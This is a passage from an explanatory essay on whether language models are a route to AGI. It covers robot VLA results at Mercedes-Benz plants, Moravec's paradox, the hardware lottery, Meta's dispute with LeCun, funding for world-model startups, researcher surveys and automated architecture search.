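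Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. Its head of robotics describes a reasoning model that observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves the robot (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Tracking progress is still difficult. The reasoning model scored 57.4% on a test of judging how far a task had progressed, though it did better than its competitors (Google, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

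A smaller VLA in the same family can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. That is less than the learner driver's 20 hours, and it works on robots with very different shapes and sensors. The tasks are much easier than driving in traffic, but the result shows that a network with extensive general training can sometimes learn a physical skill quickly.

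### From the laboratory to the car factory

Early VLAs were fragile. VLATest, a 2025 study by Zhijie Wang and colleagues, tested seven of them in automatically generated simulated scenes, varying the lighting, the camera position, the wording of the instruction and the number of distracting objects. It concluded that the models were not robust enough for practical use. Those models are now old, but the method is still good, because a robot that has learned a task properly shouldn't fail when the lighting changes.

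Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, did fairly well with simple two-fingered grippers. It succeeded at 74.2% of general pick-and-place attempts and 89.6% of precise insertions, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded less than half the time on several tasks. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called the robots slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

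The next version came out on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as DeepMind's most capable VLA. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 used it on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind calls a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Apptronik's chief executive said the model lost very little performance when it moved into the factory.

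The meaning of the 96% success rate depends on what counts as one attempt. If each bracket is an attempt and errors are independent, the robot would get a whole tray of ten right only 66% of the time. The robot corrected some gaps by itself, which would help. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that getting from 96% to 100% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things.

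Factories have used very accurate robots for decades, so accuracy on one job doesn't show that a machine has the physical ability of an 8-year-old. DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including tying a bow and moving liquid with a pipette, and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before. Results across so many tasks are better evidence of general physical ability than the factory result, although DeepMind chose the tasks.

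Meta's researchers found in 2025 that robots planning with V-JEPA 2, a learned world model, were better at picking up and placing objects than robots running Octo, a small early VLA. But there appears to be no common test of current VLAs and JEPA-based robots, so the 96% can't be compared with any figure for LeCun's approach. Researchers are also starting to combine the methods. DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations from a real scene. The robot's controller learned from these simulated situations, though it may not simulate any while it works.

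### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and people find it hard. LeCun's remark about cats is a version of this observation.

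Moravec's paradox predates language models and originally described computers that mostly ran hand-written programs. World models have not yet produced a robot with a cat's abilities either. If every known method does badly at physical tasks, that failure is only weak evidence about which method is wrong.

Evolution complicates comparisons of how much practice animals and machines need, because an animal starts with whatever evolution built into its brain. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that people may be better at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world" rather than better learners in general. A machine has to get an equivalent head start from its designers or its data.

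A shortage of data may explain much of the gap. Text was already on the internet, but recordings of hands doing housework were not, and Transformer reports that startups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Far more data exists for driving than for housework, and driving is the everyday physical skill that machines do best. That pattern fits a shortage of data better than a basic inability. LeCun can fairly reply that a kitten doesn't need thousands of hours of film, and that a method that needs them is a poor one.

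Robots can fail because of their bodies, too. A hand with weak motors and little sense of touch would be clumsy whatever controlled it. A simple check is to have a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person can tie a bow with it and the model can't, the problem is the model.

### Whether AGI needs a body

Physical ability doesn't matter under some definitions of AGI. The Hendrycks score leaves it out, and Brockman's AGI only has to work on a computer, so failure at physical tasks could not count against his claim. Under OpenAI's charter, robots are relevant to the extent that valuable work is manual. For Goldfeder and colleagues, the 20 hours are close to the central issue.

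A paralysed person is as intelligent as anyone else, which is a good reason not to require physical skill for AGI. LeCun's argument doesn't depend on that requirement. He told an audience in India that machines lack "basic physical understanding and control", and a paralysed person has the understanding. Someone who has never lifted a box can still see that a stack of boxes is about to fall. If language models lack that understanding, they should also make mistakes in desk work, such as designing a hinge or planning a warehouse. Those mistakes would count against them under nearly every definition of AGI, and engineers could look for them without building a robot.

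### Results that would count

Sorting brackets with 99.9% accuracy would be valuable to Mercedes-Benz but would hardly affect the dispute, because engineers might reach that accuracy by training a system for that one job. For the same reason, it would add little if Waymo drove another hundred million miles on the streets it already serves.

LeCun's case would be much weaker if a robot whose controller began as a language model could enter homes it had never seen, learn new chores from an hour or two of demonstrations, and do them about as well as an 8-year-old. A general model that learned to drive safely from 20 hours of driving data would be even stronger evidence against him, because he chose that test himself. In both cases, the developers would have to show that they had not separately trained a world model. Otherwise, LeCun could reasonably claim part of the credit.

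The case for language models as the right foundation would be weaker if VLAs stopped improving in unfamiliar homes while their developers kept adding robot data. It would be weaker still if a system trained on video and its own movements, without any text, beat the best VLA on the same robots with the same amount of robot data. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has good reason to run that comparison, because Observer lists robotics and industrial control among the company's target fields.

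## Whether the alternatives have had a fair trial

No system built around a world model, or taught purely by trial and error, can do the range of work that a language model can. This counts against those ideas only if people have seriously tried them. The earlier formula shows how much that condition matters, again with illustrative numbers. Suppose someone gives a rival idea a 0.3 chance of being right, and thinks a serious trial would succeed 80% of the time if the idea is right and never if it is wrong. If the idea has certainly had a serious trial without succeeding, its probability drops to

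0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08.

If there is only a 10% chance that it ever had a serious trial, the probability hardly moves, from 0.3 to about 0.28.

### The hardware lottery

Good ideas can fail because the computers of their time don't suit them. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it fits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

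Sara Hooker's main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the algorithms they needed, including backpropagation (the method for working out how each weight should change), which different people had invented in 1963, 1976 and 1988. But they used general-purpose processors, which work through instructions one after another and fetch data from memory through a single channel. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and none depends on the result of another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner.

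Companies designed GPUs for video games, but the design also suited them to training neural networks, and researchers began using them for this in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software matters in the same way. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but are awkward for neural networks. Engineers also designed several of the period's special AI computers for those languages. So part of symbolic AI's apparent lead at the time came from its tools.

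Supporters of any failed idea can use this argument as an excuse. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from any angle, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors and terribly on GPUs. It might have been a good idea held back by the chips, or it might have disappointed anyway. One way to tell is to compare how much a network learns from each example, rather than from each hour of computing. If a rival design learns more per example and is merely slower to train, its supporters can reasonably blame the hardware.

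### Did transformers just win the lottery?

Transformers fit GPUs extremely well. Financial Express' *Altman says he waited 10 years to work with Noam Shazeer* explains that the older LSTM networks processed text word by word. Each step needed the result of the one before, so an 8,000-token text took 8,000 steps in a row. In training, a transformer handles all the positions at once, so a 61-layer model goes through 61 layers in a row, however long the text is.

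The reply is that LSTMs ran on the same chips. When Google described its first AI chip in 2017, LSTMs made up 29% of its workload, and the transformer was so new that nobody had designed the hardware to favour it. Shazeer and his colleagues were frustrated by how inefficient LSTMs were, according to Financial Express, and came up with a network that made better use of the machines everyone had. That is a real merit, but a network that uses computers better is not necessarily better at producing intelligence.

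Later recurrent designs help to separate the two. The update described earlier, hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, only multiplies and adds, so after three tokens the summary is

h₃ = A³h₀ + A²Bx₁ + ABx₂ + Bx₃.

A GPU can compute these terms in parallel. It can't do this for an LSTM, which distorts its summary at every step in a way that depends on the previous step. The newer designs therefore avoid most of the LSTM's slowness in training, and they have had some success, mainly in models that keep attention in some of their layers. If slow training had been the LSTM's only weakness, these designs would probably have replaced attention entirely by now.

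But hardware now favours transformers. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, has a component called the Transformer Engine. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and noted that it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore optimise for models that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the industry could commit further to transformers and neglect designs that might be better in the long run, such as text diffusion. Text diffusion is an odd example, since most diffusion language models are transformers, and filling in many words at once suits a GPU.

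Current chips don't put JEPA at a disadvantage either, because LeCun's systems also use transformers. Sutton has a much stronger case that hardware has held his approach back. He wants a system to learn from each experience as it comes, and GPUs are bad at that. Using one weight on one example takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, but a recent Nvidia chip can do roughly 600 operations in the time it takes to read one weight from memory. With one example at a time, the chip uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Companies avoid this waste by processing hundreds of examples of stored text together, but a single agent learning as it goes can't do this because it has only one experience at a time.

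*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers address this by writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to make it. Sutton hopes to run an agent on 20 watts, which would almost certainly require that kind of cooperation between researchers and manufacturers.

### Research and product at Meta

Meta funded both sides of the dispute for years. LeCun founded its research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. FAIR created PyTorch, now the most common software for training neural networks, so LeCun's own laboratory helped give language models their advantage in software. FAIR also developed both Meta's first Llama language models and JEPA.

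In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed users. LeCun told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. In June Meta brought in Alexandr Wang through a $14 billion deal with his company, Scale AI. Wang took charge of a new superintelligence effort centred on language models and technically became LeCun's boss.

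LeCun told the newspaper that Wang learned fast but had no research experience, and that the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". He also said the split began before Llama 4. In his account, his researchers had produced new ideas that the product teams should have used, but the teams chose what was safe and proven. Staying became "politically difficult", and in November 2025 he announced he was leaving to found AMI Labs.

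Meta has given its side mostly through announcements. In April 2025 it denied training Llama 4 on test questions, which is a different charge from the one LeCun later confirmed. In July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight. If so, Meta had little reason to start again with another method. In October the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR but none in Wang's new group. Wang said a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

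LeCun had a stake in his account, since he had lost an argument at work and had a new company to promote. But we don't have to rely on him for evidence of the job cuts, which fit his account. Wang's account also makes sense, because a company that has fallen behind with a method that works for its competitors should probably suspect its own execution before blaming the method.

That reasoning puts new approaches at a disadvantage. When Meta's language model flopped, the company spent far more on language models, because OpenAI and Google had shown that the method worked. If a JEPA model had flopped, the failure would have looked like proof that JEPA didn't work, since nobody else had succeeded with it.

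JEPA had a better chance at Meta than most unfashionable ideas get. It had several years, excellent researchers and the backing of a rich company, but Meta never built it at a scale comparable to that of its language models. V-JEPA 2 had about 1.2 billion parameters, while Llama 4 Maverick, released two months earlier, had 400 billion.

By September 2026 Meta had successfully launched Muse, a new family of models with an assistant, and Andrew Tulloch, a researcher who had put off leaving until then, was leaving (Albergotti, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026). The turn to language models gave Meta a product, but whether Meta gave up a better idea for it depends on what AMI Labs does next.

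### A billion dollars each

AMI Labs, World Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, the companies behind three of the best-known alternatives, have now raised about $3.1 billion between them. AMI Labs raised its money at a valuation of $3.5 billion. World Labs builds systems that generate three-dimensional scenes.

| What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|
| World Labs | About $1 billion |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion |
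| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion |
| Google's 2024 deal to bring back Shazeer and his team | $2.7 billion |
| Meta's 2025 deal that brought in Wang | $14 billion |
| Meta's capital spending in 2025 | About $72 billion |

The last figure covers more than language models, because Meta's data centres also run the systems that select advertisements and videos. Even so, Meta spent as much about every 16 days as all three startups have raised in total. Google's deal for one researcher and his team cost nearly as much as that total.

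A billion dollars is still plenty for a first trial. Hooker cites an estimate that GPT-3, the model that convinced many people that language models were worth scaling up, cost over $12 million to train. AMI Labs has raised more than 80 times that. If world models are as good as LeCun thinks, AMI Labs can afford to build something equally convincing. If none of the three has done so in a few years, lack of money will be a poor explanation.

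Chollet complained in 2024 that OpenAI had drawn money away from other approaches. That was probably true then, but the boom has since funded many of its critics. Nvidia, which earns enormous sums selling chips for language models, invested in all three startups. LeCun and Silver did much of the research behind their companies while working at Meta and Google. It is hard to imagine investors giving a billion dollars to a company with no product if ChatGPT hadn't shown how much AI could earn.

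The investments are weak evidence of who is right. An investor who thinks a successful AMI Labs would be worth $500 billion can justify a $3.5 billion valuation by giving it only a 0.7% chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting and dilution from later share sales. An investor can also own shares in both AMI Labs and OpenAI.

Both camps now stand to gain from being believed, just as they do from their definitions of AGI. Hooker has also since co-founded a startup, Adaption Labs, that is betting against ever-larger models. LeCun held his view for years while working for a company that would have preferred him to keep quiet, so money can't explain why he formed it, though it might make him slower to give it up. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as LeCun's concession about code and mathematics and Altman's bet that something much better than the transformer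 exists.

### OpenAI hires an inventor of the transformer

OpenAI is acting on that bet. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer from Google to lead its research on AI architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. 龙 reports in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”* that he will look for new architectures and keep developing the transformer.

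Shazeer's disagreement with Google was the reverse of LeCun's with Meta, where the product side wanted what was proven and LeCun wanted something new. Shazeer had helped build a chatbot and wanted to release it, but executives kept refusing because they worried about the company's reputation. He left in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later.

His appointment gives some alternatives, though probably not all, a serious trial inside a company with vast computing power. An architecture team at OpenAI will naturally start with the network's design and judge a new design by how well it does what GPT already does. That would not test LeCun's objection to the training objective or Silver's plan to do without human text. The hiring is also consistent with Brockman's view that the choice of network is a detail.

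Access to computing power decides whose ideas get a trial, within companies as well as between them. Former Google employees say its researchers have to navigate internal politics to get computing power, according to Hindustan Times. Getting it is even harder outside the companies, and AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, describes researchers moving into industry partly because the hardware is there.

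### What researchers believe

In the AAAI report's survey, which critics of language models quote more often than any other, about 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew a share in that range, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. Those who chose the AGI questions may also have had stronger opinions than the rest.

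The wording matters even more, because the question was about scaling up all current approaches, not about improving them or about language models in particular. Someone who expected gains from pretraining to level off, but expected RL and better harnesses to make up the difference, could truthfully have answered "unlikely". Much of the progress since then did come from RL and longer reasoning, so the majority may have been right about scaling even if LeCun is wrong about language models.

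Some of the reasons behind the answers also seem out of date. IBM's *Beyond big models* quotes Francesca Rossi, who led the study as AAAI's president, as saying that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks". That was reasonable in early 2025, but it would be hard to defend for the models of late 2026. In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question thought human-level reasoning would need at least half symbolic techniques, but it is not obvious what "half" would mean for a system like Claude working with Lean.

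A newer survey suggests opinion is divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI research between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the Navier–Stokes result and before the Riemann proof.

| Does AGI need a fundamental breakthrough? | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes | 52.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
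| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

With so few people, random error alone could put the true share for "yes" anywhere from about 43% to 62%. The two surveys also asked different people different questions, so the fall from 76% to 52% doesn't show that critics changed their minds. Some of the answers are puzzling too. In the survey with the 52% result, 23 people (22.3%) said AGI already exists, but only 20 said current methods are enough, so at least three people think we have AGI without being sure that current methods can produce it.

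Another survey shows how much a question's wording can change the answers. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Since rewording a question can move a forecast by 56 years, a single percentage about "current approaches" is weak evidence.

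Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample, because those companies now publish less. Most of the AAAI respondents were also outside industry. Researchers outside the companies haven't seen the unreleased models, but fewer of them have a stake in the outcome. Together, the surveys show that doubts about the present methods are common among AI researchers. They don't show majority support for any particular replacement, because respondents weren't asked about LeCun's plan or Sutton's.

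### Language models as inventors

The next architecture may come from language models themselves. Machines have been designing neural networks for about a decade. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to write descriptions of others. A program built and trained each network described, and that network's accuracy served as the reward for the first. After trying 12,800 designs on 800 GPUs, the system found an image network slightly better than comparable human designs. In a separate search, it found a recurrent unit that predicted text better than the LSTM.

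Zoph and Le limited their automated search to recurrent units, so it could never have found the transformer. Within a year, eight people at Google had published the transformer, and hardly anyone needed a better recurrent unit.

Later searches started from the transformer. In 2021 David So and colleagues, also at Google, used a program that made random changes to a transformer and kept the versions that learned fastest. Two of the changes it found were easy to copy. One squares the output of a function inside each layer, and the other mixes information from neighbouring tokens just before attention. In one comparison, the new design needed about a quarter of the computation to reach the same quality as the original.

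Language models have since taken over more of the work. In a July 2025 paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Yixiu Liu and colleagues had language-model agents propose designs, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. In 1,773 experiments, the agents found 106 designs that the researchers counted as state of the art. All were variants of linear attention, a form of attention that people had already invented and that needs less computation, and the networks were small. The search took 20,000 GPU-hours, or 12 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, so a large company could search far more widely.

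In these cases, the machines improved types of design that people had already chosen, and nothing they found replaced the transformer in leading models. A search can only find what its score rewards. If the score is how well a small network predicts text after a few hours on a GPU, the search will favour networks that predict text and suit GPUs, which automates the hardware lottery. A search for the kind of system LeCun wants would have to score how well it plans in an unfamiliar environment. A search for the kind of system Sutton wants would be harder still, because each candidate would have to run for months to show whether it keeps learning that long.

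AI could also make the lottery fairer. Unusual designs run slowly partly because nobody has written fast code for them, and language models are good at writing such code. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses its Gemini models to improve programs, sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. The same kind of system could do as much for capsule networks or Sutton's learning algorithms, which no large company's engineers have ever tuned.

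If language models did find a different architecture that led to AGI, the critics would be right that AGI needed something else, but the defenders would be right that building better language models was a way to get there, and LeCun would have been wrong to call them an off-ramp. The credit would depend on who had the idea. If people thought of the new architecture and agents only wrote the code, language models would have been useful in a way that LeCun has always allowed. If the agents thought of it themselves, Cao and Sutton would also have to give up their claims that such models can't have new ideas or make real discoveries.
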